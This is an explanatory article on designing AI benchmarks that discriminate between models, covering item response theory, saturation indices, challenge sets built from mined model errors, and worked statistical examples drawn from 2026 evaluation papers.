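# Building test sets that separate AI models by capability: mined errors, graded difficulty and trap questions

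## What makes a test question tell models apart

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Each item in a benchmark is one question or task together with its scoring rule. Most scoring rules compare the model's output with an answer key, which is the answer or check accepted as correct. For a multiple-choice question the key is a letter, and for a programming task it may be a set of automatic tests that the model's code has to pass. A model's score is usually the share of items it got right, and leaderboards rank models by that score.

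A ranking of models means something only where scores differ by more than luck would produce, and often they don't. Scores can bunch near the top of the scale (a ceiling effect) or near zero or guessing level (a floor effect), and both hide real differences between models. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of turn-based games that come without rules or stated goals, has shown both effects. At its launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organisation that runs it, put humans at 100% and frontier AI at 0.26%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, both from October, were listed there at 0.42% and 0.17%. The games separate the strong group from the weak one very well but are close to useless for ordering the models within either group.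 Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page, which tracks scores on graduate-level science questions, because of a ceiling effect. The top three scores there lie between 94.70% and 95.45%.

### Which items do the work

An average score doesn't show which items produced a difference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the item-by-item results of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that AI coding agents try to fix. They used the public leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026, with submissions from 2023 to 2025. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 items and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 can affect how those ten rank. The top two systems tied at 396 solved, but each solved 18 items that the other missed.

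A question that every model passes or every model fails doesn't affect the differences between their scores. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) dropped 1,685 of 20,986 questions (8%) before their main analysis because every text-generating model in their panel of 114 gave the same answer. A panel is the group of models whose answers are used to choose questions or measure their difficulty.

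Test makers in education have long used two statistics to judge items. An item's classical difficulty is the share of test takers who pass it, so a high value means an easy item. Its discrimination is the correlation between passing it and the score on all the other items. Including the item in that score would partly correlate it with itself.

Suppose six models score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the rest of a test. The three strongest pass item X and the three weakest fail it. On item Y, the models with 40, 60 and 80 pass, and those with 50, 70 and 90 fail. Half the models pass each item, so the items have the same classical difficulty. But the correlation with the rest of the test is 0.88 for X and −0.29 for Y. Passing X is good evidence that a model is strong, while passing Y is, if anything, slight evidence that it is weak.

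Items like Y exist in widely used benchmarks. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the same statistics to 66 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. One MMLU item has a discrimination of 0.84. Others have values near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on those items than weaker models. Such a value is a reason to reread the question, because the answer key may be wrong or the item may require a skill that the rest of the test barely covers.

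### Putting models and items on one scale

Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* that both classical statistics, difficulty and discrimination, depend on who took the test. The same question can look easy when frontier models take the test and hard when small ones do. Its discrimination tends to be higher when the test takers differ widely in strength.

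Item response theory is a family of statistical models that tries to get around this by estimating the strength of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together, from one table of right and wrong answers. Frederic Lord laid the groundwork in the early 1950s, Allan Birnbaum introduced the logistic formulas later in that decade, and Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. In the Rasch model the chance that a model passes an item depends only on the distance between two numbers, the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

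P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty here, unlike classical difficulty, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of solving the item, and higher values mean harder items. One unit of ability above the difficulty raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and four units to 98%. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore choose a zero by convention, commonly by setting the average ability of the panel to zero.

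The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally well. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination of its own, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When a is large, the chance of success climbs steeply around the item's difficulty; when a is near zero, the chance barely changes with ability, so strong and weak models pass about equally often. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both versions to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the equal-discrimination assumption on all eight. The Rasch model is still better to reason with because its arithmetic is shorter.

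A model that guesses at random gets a four-option multiple-choice question right about a quarter of the time, so the three-parameter item response model also includes a minimum chance of success. A question's difficulty is then the ability level at which the chance of success is halfway between that minimum and 100%, which is 62.5% for four options.

### Why an even chance is the most useful

An item separates two models well when a small difference in ability makes a large difference in the chance of success, relative to the noise in a single answer. Under the Rasch formula, if p is the chance of success, the slope of p against ability and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer are both p(1−p). The information an item gives about ability is the squared slope divided by the variance, which is also p(1−p).

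The information, p(1−p), is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It drops to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In the two-parameter model, the slope gains a factor a, so the information becomes a²p(1−p), which peaks at a²/4. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

For example, suppose two models have abilities 1 and 0, and every item has difficulty 0.5, exactly between them. The stronger model is expected to pass 62.2% of the items and the weaker 37.8%, a gap of 24.5 percentage points. The test needs enough items for that gap to stand out from chance. The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors, which the gap between two equally good models would exceed, in one direction or the other, about one time in twenty.

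Each item adds 0.235 to the variance of each model's score, and 0.47 to the variance of the difference between the scores. Over n items, the expected gap is 0.245n correct answers, with a standard error of the square root of 0.47n. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 standard errors gives n = 1.96² × 0.47 / 0.245², or about 30 items.

On items of difficulty −4, the same two models pass 99.3% and 98.2% of the time. The answers are much less noisy, with a combined variance of 0.0243, but the gap has shrunk to 1.13 points, and the formula squares the gap. The number of items needed is 1.96² × 0.0243 / 0.0113², or about 730.

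| Item difficulty | Model with ability 1 passes | Model with ability 0 passes | Gap in points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 | about 730 |
| −2 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | about 110 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 | about 30 |
| 3 | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 | about 110 |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.1 | about 730 |

The table is symmetrical. Items of difficulty 5 lie as far above the two models as items of difficulty −4 lie below them, and in both cases it takes 730 items to tell the models apart. Making a test harder therefore helps only until the items reach the models' level. Beyond that point, each further step in difficulty raises the number of items needed by as much as the matching step below that level reduced it.

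These counts are minimums for two reasons. First, if the expected gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, an actual test of that size would cross the threshold only about half the time. Crossing it 80% of the time takes about 60 items of difficulty 0.5, or about 1,500 of difficulty −4. Second, the calculation assumes that the answers are independent once ability and difficulty are given. Ten rewordings of one question break that assumption and add much less information than ten separate questions.

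The number of items needed also depends on discrimination (a) and guessing. With items of difficulty 0.5, separating the two models takes about 30 items when a = 1, about 7 when a = 2, and about 120 when a = 0.5. If the items are four-option questions with a guessing floor of 25%, the 30 rises to about 50, because lucky guesses shrink the gap between the two models' scores.

Most real tests mix items of different difficulty. On a hypothetical test with 30 items of difficulty 0.5 and 70 of difficulty −4, the model with ability 1 can expect to score 88.2% and the model with ability 0 can expect 80.1%. The overall scores don't show that 7.3 points of this 8.1-point gap come from the 30 harder items and 0.8 from the 70 easy ones.

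So no item is informative for all models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a language model whose ability rises steadily during training and computed the information of each item in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The most informative items were very easy at the start of the run and very difficult at the end, and the set kept changing in between.

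### Where the picture stops holding

Both formulas give each model a single number for ability, so a model with higher ability must have a better chance on every item, whatever the item is about. Real models don't always follow this pattern. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two variants of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on 5,761 reasoning items. Their totals differ by seven correct answers, but OpenBuddy is better at questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug is better at logical deductions about three objects. The near-tie in ability would mislead someone who needs a model for deduction. A single ability number works best as a summary of one fairly narrow kind of task, and even there it is an approximation.

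Difficulty remains relative to the models in the panel. In principle, item response theory removes this dependence, but Hambleton and Jones point out that it does so only where the statistical model fits the data. There is also too little data to fit at the edges of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no model in the panel has solved all effectively receive the same maximum difficulty. The next model release may be able to solve one of these items and be far from solving another, but the table of answers can't be used to tell them apart.

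Discrimination also depends on the panel. In the SWE-bench data, the items on which the top ten systems all agree had a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the 164 items that still separate those ten (1.82). This is because Liu and colleagues estimated discrimination over all 134 submissions, and the items the top ten agree on had sharply separated the systems of 2023 from those of 2025. A builder who picked items by that statistic alone would have filled a test for the best systems with items that they all pass.

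A question that every model fails may require a skill none of them has, or it may be broken, with a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a check that rejects correct work. Both kinds produce the same result, a score of zero for every model. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 questions about images and found 695 that all 12 models failed. Manual checks found defects in 27.8% of those 695. Selecting questions for difficulty alone would have kept the defective ones along with the hard ones.

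### Where hard items come from

A challenge set is a set of items built or chosen to be hard in a known way, so that models score differently on it. Builders have three main sources for such items. The first is past errors. If a model miscounts the days between two dates whenever a leap year intervenes, a builder can write new date questions that include a leap year and see which other models get them wrong. The second is graded difficulty, which presents one task at several levels, such as a seating puzzle with three, five, seven and nine people, in the hope that each model fails from some level upward. The third is trap items, which have a clear right answer and a tempting wrong one that a specific faulty habit leads to. For example, a famous riddle with one detail changed is a trap for a model that recites the familiar solution.

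In all three cases, the builder is guessing how difficult an item will be. A nine-person puzzle may be trivial for every model of interest, or too hard for all of them. The only way to find out is to calibrate the items, which means running a panel of models on them to place their difficulty on a common scale.

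## Checking whether an existing benchmark still separates models

Before writing new items, a builder has to decide which models the test must tell apart. A developer may want to compare this month's version of a model with last month's. A buyer may care only about the few strongest models on the market, and someone studying trends may want one scale that runs from small open models to the best commercial ones. These purposes require items of different difficulty, because an item gives the most information about models that have roughly an even chance of solving it.

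Two versions of one model usually have similar ability, so separating them takes many items with difficulty near that level. In the Rasch model, about 30 such items separate two models one unit of ability apart, but separating models 0.3 units apart takes about 340.

A test for models of widely varying ability needs items at every level of difficulty, although only some of the items will help with any one comparison. *AutoformBench* (2026) has such a spread in its 341 tasks, which ask models to formalise advanced mathematics in the proof language Lean. Of these tasks, 129 are solved by all nine models, 153 by only some, and 59 by none. But GPT-6 Astra solves 281 of the 282 tasks that at least one model solves. A successor could therefore beat it by at most 60 tasks, 59 of which no model has yet solved.

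A benchmark meant to separate the strongest few models needs tasks that look too hard for the rest. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, the difficulty of the median task roughly matches the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5. It passes 58% of its runs, and 16 of the 48 tasks were not passed by any agent. The tasks are hard enough for comparing the strongest agents, but there are few of them. If results vary independently, two agents that each pass about half of the 48 tasks must differ by about 20 percentage points before the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

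A benchmark can separate some models but not others. Frontier models solve about 99% of the 642 coding tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). The benchmark also has a Hard split of 51 selected tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. This split clearly separates frontier models from the rest but can't rank the top four.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check from a leaderboard alone whether a benchmark still separates the top models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but not close to that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated. In that case, the best models may share a weakness that later models overcome, or the test may be too noisy or faulty to show real differences.

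Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the noise in that gap. With s₁ and s₅ as the two scores, written as fractions, the calculation is:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / effective number of items]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation "very high" at 0.9 and above, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3 and "very low" below 0.01.

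Unusually, the effective number of items is by default the square root of the actual number. Benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the actual numbers, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would rarely count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also tried the two extremes, counting every item and ignoring test size altogether.

Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 500 items. The choice of effective size decides the label:

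| Effective number of items | SE of the gap, in points | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 33.6 | 0.06 | 0.996 | very high |
| 22.4 (square root of 500) | 7.1 | 0.28 | 0.92 | very high |
| 500 (every item counted) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.17 | low |

Every row uses the same models and answers. Under the default, the fifth model's score would have to drop to about 75% for the gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. With all 500 items counted, a score just under 92% would be enough.

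An R of 1.33 in the last row is still below 1.96, so the two models remain statistically indistinguishable. The "low" label therefore doesn't show that the benchmark works. The index also uses only the highest and lowest of five scores. Five equally good models whose scores vary independently would have an average R of about 1.6 from luck alone, which gives an index of about 0.08. So when every item is counted, a benchmark that can't separate its top five models at all would usually be labelled "low".

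The study's sensitivity check supports this. When the index used the full item count instead of its square root, the order of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them kept their label. When the index ignored size, 23.3% kept their label, and when it used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for judging a single one. For a single benchmark, a builder learns more from the raw gap and its standard error at the real item count.

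The index also covers only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues take the best observed score as the ceiling, so any tight cluster at the top of a leaderboard lies close to its own ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%. Math-500, a set of competition problems, has a lower index of 0.92 although its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. On a 500-item test, the formula gives 0.93 both for scores of 99% and 98% and for scores of 2% and 1%. Only the level of the scores shows whether the models have solved nearly all of the test or still fail much of it.

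### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from the reports that large developers publish with their models. With the default settings, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks released within the past 24 months to 54.5% among those older than 60 months. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age still had an effect in a regression that included the other properties. The size effect comes partly from the index's formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error. Scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.92 on 500 items but 0.45 on 50,000. More items do make a test more precise, but the correlation with size is not independent evidence that large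 benchmarks resist saturation.

Several common precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, although four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a real benefit. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice. Questions generated from templates did not differ significantly from freely written ones. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which modestly supports spending money on the questions rather than on secrecy or format.

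Saturation can also be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined task, top models that converge near its ceiling may have mastered the task. A builder who then makes the questions harder will be measuring something else, perhaps something nobody needs. Saturation is a problem when the scores converge although the models still differ in ways that matter to users.

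A benchmark may still separate models that all score near 100% on single attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four related prompts. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related variants.

Requiring four correct answers out of four widens the spread between models, but some of the increase is just arithmetic. If failures are independent, models that succeed 98% and 96% of the time will get all four answers right 92% and 85% of the time. The gap grows from 2 points to 7, but detecting it takes about 575 answers in groups of four, compared with about 560 single answers. The stricter rule adds information when models fail in different patterns, for instance when one always misses the same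 few questions and another misses many questions, but each only occasionally.

### Looking at the items

A leaderboard can show that the top scores have converged, but to find out why, a builder needs each model's answers to individual items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 12 models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and GPQA Diamond. Eight of the models were strong at the time, and four were chosen because they were weak.

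They fitted a four-parameter model, which keeps the difficulty, discrimination (a) and guessing floor (c) of the three-parameter model and adds an upper limit (d) on the chance of success:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The upper limit allows for questions that even an excellent model sometimes gets wrong, perhaps because the wording is vague. One neural network estimates the values for the models and another estimates those for the questions. The formula combines these values into a predicted chance that a model answers a question correctly. The predictions were right for 80% of answers, compared with about 72% for conventional fitting methods.

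The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. So even the hardest questions were fairly easy for the best models of the time, and today's models are stronger.

As in the SWE-bench data, discrimination was a poor guide when the items were too easy for the models. MATH, a set of competition problems, ranked first of the 11 benchmarks on average discrimination but tenth on average information about ability. GPQA Diamond ranked last on discrimination but first on information.

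Zhou and colleagues then compared rankings from different subsets of items with a reference ranking based on human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the weak models, the ranking from all the items had a tau of only 0.24, or agreement on about 62% of pairs. The ranking from the 1,000 most informative items had a tau of 0.90, or agreement on about 95% of pairs. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination gave a tau of 0.38, and the strong models' scores on them hardly varied.

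So the old benchmarks still held some items that could rank strong models, among tens of thousands that could not. A builder may be able to assemble a usable test from existing items before writing new ones, and a plot of item difficulties against the target models' abilities will show where items are missing. The values for single items should be treated with caution because each item's four numbers are estimated from only twelve right-or-wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues showed that the estimates stay fairly stable when the model is refit on a random subset of the items, but this doesn't show that they would stay stable with a different panel. The reference ranking also reflects people's preferences, which are not quite the same as ability, and it covers only a handful of strong models.

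### When every model fails

A benchmark can also fail to separate models because all of them score near zero. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 85 visual questions that includes counting faces and connected shapes. In July 2026 the best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). Three human participants averaged 96.1%, so the questions are answerable. The difference between 9 and 3 correct answers is only about 1.8 standard errors, and GPT-5.5 got 2 right without seeing the images, so the test separates the models poorly.

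Low scores can come from strict scoring as well as from hard questions. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, all seven models scored zero on 129 of 306 tasks. Some of those zeros were near misses, because a design has to pass feasibility checks before it earns any credit. On one 3D-modelling task, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 94.75% of the required grid, but the threshold was 98%. Partial credit below the threshold might separate models that now tie at zero, provided that a nearly feasible design is worth something to the user.

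The test setup can also lower scores. Frontier models scored 0.26% at launch on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With them, it solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. In half a year the games had gone from too hard to too easy for the best model, partly because of the setup.

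Faulty questions and faulty grading can also make scores plateau at a low level, as OpenAI found with the tests in SWE-bench Verified. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a benchmark with a reported score of 32.29%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 87% on the questions that the auditors checked and kept. The two figures are not directly comparable because nobody has measured a corrected score for the whole benchmark, but a builder who relied on the 32% would have greatly overestimated the room for improvement on those questions.

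When every model scores near zero, the builder should read some of the failed answers and rerun a few items with more generous settings. If the failures are genuine, easier versions of the same tasks can separate today's models, and the hard versions are worth keeping for later models.

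## Turning past errors into targeted questions

A model's past errors are the cheapest evidence of what it finds hard, but a single error makes a poor test question. It may have been bad luck or a fault in the grading, and even a real error shows only that the model got one question wrong. The cause is more useful, because a builder who knows it can write any number of new questions. Finding and checking a cause takes seven steps:

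1. Collect failures.
2. Run each failed item several more times to see whether the failure recurs.
3. Discard the failures that are the test's fault.
4. Group the rest by cause.
5. State each cause as a prediction, such as "fails when the period crosses a month end".
6. Write new items that meet this condition and matching items that avoid it.
7. Keep the cause only if the model does clearly worse on the new items that meet the condition.

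In an invented example, a company uses a model to answer questions about contracts, and a customer complains about a notice period. The customer had asked which date falls thirty days before 1 March 2028, and the model answered 30 January. The right answer is 31 January, because 2028 is a leap year. The model may fail to account for leap days, or it may miscount whenever a period crosses the end of a month. The mistake may also have been a one-time error.

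### Collecting failures

Every evaluation produces a record of which items the model failed, but most publishers release only the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that they should publish the full record, and presents the OpenEval archive as a demonstration. OpenEval holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry can store the question, the exact input the model received, the settings, the response and the score. Researchers need the exact input to repeat a failure, and they have little evidence of its cause unless they can read the response.

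The paper's item analysis also shows where mining is likely to find useful errors. It covers 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 72 models from after June 2024. Many of the questions had become easy for these models and so offer few failures to mine. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of questions with low discrimination than MMLU, as its designers intended, although the MMLU figures come from a different and older group of models. Some questions discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them, so failures on those questions deserve extra suspicion.

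One objection to such releases is that published questions leak into training data. According to the paper, publishing helps developers filter questions out, since they can filter only the ones they know about, and benchmark owners can hold items back or delay publication. Filtering depends on developers choosing to do it, so delay is the safer option for a new challenge set. The other objection is that releases take extra work. The responses already exist, but someone still has to convert, check and store them.

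Teams with a product can also mine their bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It argues that this is enough early on because each change to a young product tends to have a large effect. However, 20 to 50 tasks are too few for close comparisons between models.

### Repeating each failure

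A model often answers the same question differently from one run to the next, so some failures are due to chance. If a model solves each of 1,000 items 80% of the time, it will fail about 200 of them in one run. If it tries those 200 again with nothing changed, it will solve about 160. A developer who had edited the prompt between the two runs might think the edit fixed those 160.

Repeating the test separates these chance failures from lasting ones. Suppose instead that the model always fails 100 of the 1,000 items and has a 90% chance of solving each of the other 900 on any run. It fails about 190 items on the first run, 90 of them by chance. It fails about 109 items on both of the first two runs and about 101 on all three, and nearly all of those 101 are lasting failures.

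Items that a model fails only sometimes can still be useful. An item it solves 80% of the time is fairly close to its level and may separate it from other models. But the builder should estimate this rate from the reruns alone, because the item was selected for the model's failure on the first run.

Reruns help only if they are independent. Anthropic warns that leftover files or memory shortages can make several agent runs fail for the same reason, and advises starting each run from a clean environment.

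### Discarding the test's own faults

Some failures recur because the test rejects correct work. According to Anthropic, a task that a frontier model never passes in 100 attempts is most often broken. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive agent setup, the model scored 95%. A builder who had mined the original failures would have learned little about the model, since roughly nine in ten of them disappeared.

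An agent's log often shows whether the agent or something else caused a failure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes using Docent, a tool that finds specific behaviour with language models, to sort logs from three benchmarks. The categories separate the agent's errors, such as violating instructions, from barriers in the environment, such as a website that demands a CAPTCHA. People then checked a sample of the flagged logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) shows how to detect errors by the simulated customer in τ-Bench Airline, which is played by a second model. If the customer gives the wrong flight date, the agent's wrong booking is not evidence of a weakness in the agent.

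Reading the logs doesn't settle whether the answer key itself is right, which needs separate checks.

### Grouping failures by cause

The easiest way to group failures is by skill. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this for existing benchmarks. A language model describes the skill each item requires, and a clustering algorithm arranges the descriptions in a tree that runs from broad skills down to single items. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a user-chosen threshold. EvalTree reports the branch as a weakness only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches also fall below the threshold. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic operations, EvalTree searches further down the tree instead of reporting "algebra" as a weakness.

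The test matters because a model can score low on a small branch by luck. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model solves 8 of 20 items. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low or lower 5.7% of the time. If the model solved 16 of 40 items, which is also 40%, the probability would be only 0.8%.

On MATH, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the items about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues also checked the reported weaknesses of several models on items kept out of the search, and accuracy was generally below the threshold for a weakness there too. EvalTree located weak spots more precisely than two earlier methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff uses a language model to describe what distinguishes a sample of failed items from a sample of solved ones, while QualEval sorts items into a flat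 list of skills. Identifying 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in model usage with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

One apparent weakness resulted from the test's design. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about sensitive communication. Many prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

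Models can fail questions on the same skill for different reasons. Ten failed date questions might include five forgotten leap days, three misread contracts and two answers in the wrong format. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) therefore grouped failures by cause in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. Their analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps a correct solution needs and labels the first major error. They derived 17 categories from about 7,000 failures sampled across 83 models and 35 datasets.

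About 44% of errors on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks known for requiring reasoning, had little to do with reasoning. Most of these were technical errors, such as miscalculations, miscounts and incomplete answers. A test builder who treated every failure on these benchmarks as weak reasoning would write many questions that target the wrong weakness.

The evidence for these labels is mixed. A second model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time, but a random alternative is usually easy to reject. More convincingly, the error categories for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro were distributed similarly to those in an earlier manual analysis. But a label such as "computation error" is still too broad to write questions from, because it doesn't specify when the computation goes wrong.

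*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to find where a weakness begins and ends. The system searches for new failures automatically and clusters failures by the question and a description of the error together. It then gives a language model typical failures from the middle of a cluster, along with failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model solved. In the notice-period example, a failed question about March 2028 next to a solved one about March 2027 would point to the leap day. Between 32% and 51% of failures, depending on the model, fitted no cluster, and it is better to leave these unexplained than to force them into a group.

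Comparing many models' answers can reveal a cause of errors that no single failure shows. Task 15 of bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, is meant to test simple deduction. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, the model must say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* groups these items by which models solved them, and the groups largely match the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" are in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" are in another. So the scores partly reflect which animal a model tends to name.

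### Testing the cause on new questions

The complaint about the notice period suggested two possible causes of the error, the leap day and the month end. Four questions can begin to distinguish them. A short program that subtracts 30 days from a date generates the answer key.

| Which date is 30 days before… | Crosses a month end | Crosses 29 February | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2028 | no | no | 1 March 2028 |
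| 1 April 2028 | yes | no | 2 March 2028 |
| 1 March 2027 | yes | no | 30 January 2027 |
| 1 March 2028 | yes | yes | 31 January 2028 |

The last two questions differ only in the year. If the model repeatedly solves the 2027 version and fails the 2028 version, the wording and the month ends can't be the reason. The wrong answer also helps identify the mistake. A model that counts 28 days in February arrives at 30 January 2028, while one that goes back a calendar month arrives at 1 February.

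One pair proves little, so suppose the builder writes 40 pairs with varied dates, periods and contract wording. If the model fails 24 of the leap-day items and 4 of the matched items, the gap of 50 percentage points is about 5.5 standard errors, and the builder keeps leap days as the suspected cause. If it fails 8 leap-day items and 4 matched items, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck.

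The original failures can't confirm a cause because the builder chose the cause to fit them. Testing many causes creates a similar problem, because of 20 false causes tested at the 5% level, one on average will pass by luck. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of branches it tests, so users have to allow for this when they set the threshold. A simple precaution is to retest every cause that passes, using a second batch of new items.

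*TRUE* (2026) describes how to test a suspected cause of a model's errors by editing existing questions. The method adds the suspected cause to questions the model solved and removes it from questions the model failed, recalculating the answers where necessary. If the suspicion is correct, the model should start to fail questions in the first group and solve more in the second.

Tests of a behaviour should also include cases where the model shouldn't show it. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored perfectly.

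In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at the whole procedure, but without matched items. They started with 189 questions that GPT-4 had failed and had it summarise the patterns behind them, which produced 14 patterns. GPT-4 then wrote 40 new questions per pattern in each round, and people judged whether its answers were right. Over two rounds of revision, the researchers dropped the patterns whose questions GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, leaving eight. They then built a benchmark of 1,835 questions across 30 topics, on which GPT-4 scored 45%.

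But on four of the eight patterns, GPT-4 answered between 57% and 68% of the final questions correctly. Those patterns would have failed under the researchers' own rule. Selection on small samples may explain part of the drop, but the topics had also changed, and the researchers had filtered out 565 questions. They had no matched items to test whether the patterns made questions harder at all.

### What users report and what logs contain

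The number of complaints in a support queue can misrepresent how common an error is. Suppose 1,000 users receive a wrong notice date and 2% of them notice and report it, while 100 users receive a rude reply and half of them complain. The queue then contains 20 reports about dates and 50 about rudeness, although the date error is ten times as common. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

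Conversation logs contain failures that nobody reported. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. In one case, a user asked ambiguously for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the model's code deleted entire rows. The method misses errors that leave the user content. For example, a wrong notice date may not upset the user until someone disputes it.

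Tests built from failures can't show how common those failures are. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results on Production Benchmarks, a set built around conversations that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. It introduced the set because its earlier tests had become relatively saturated, and unrepresentative questions are acceptable for that purpose.

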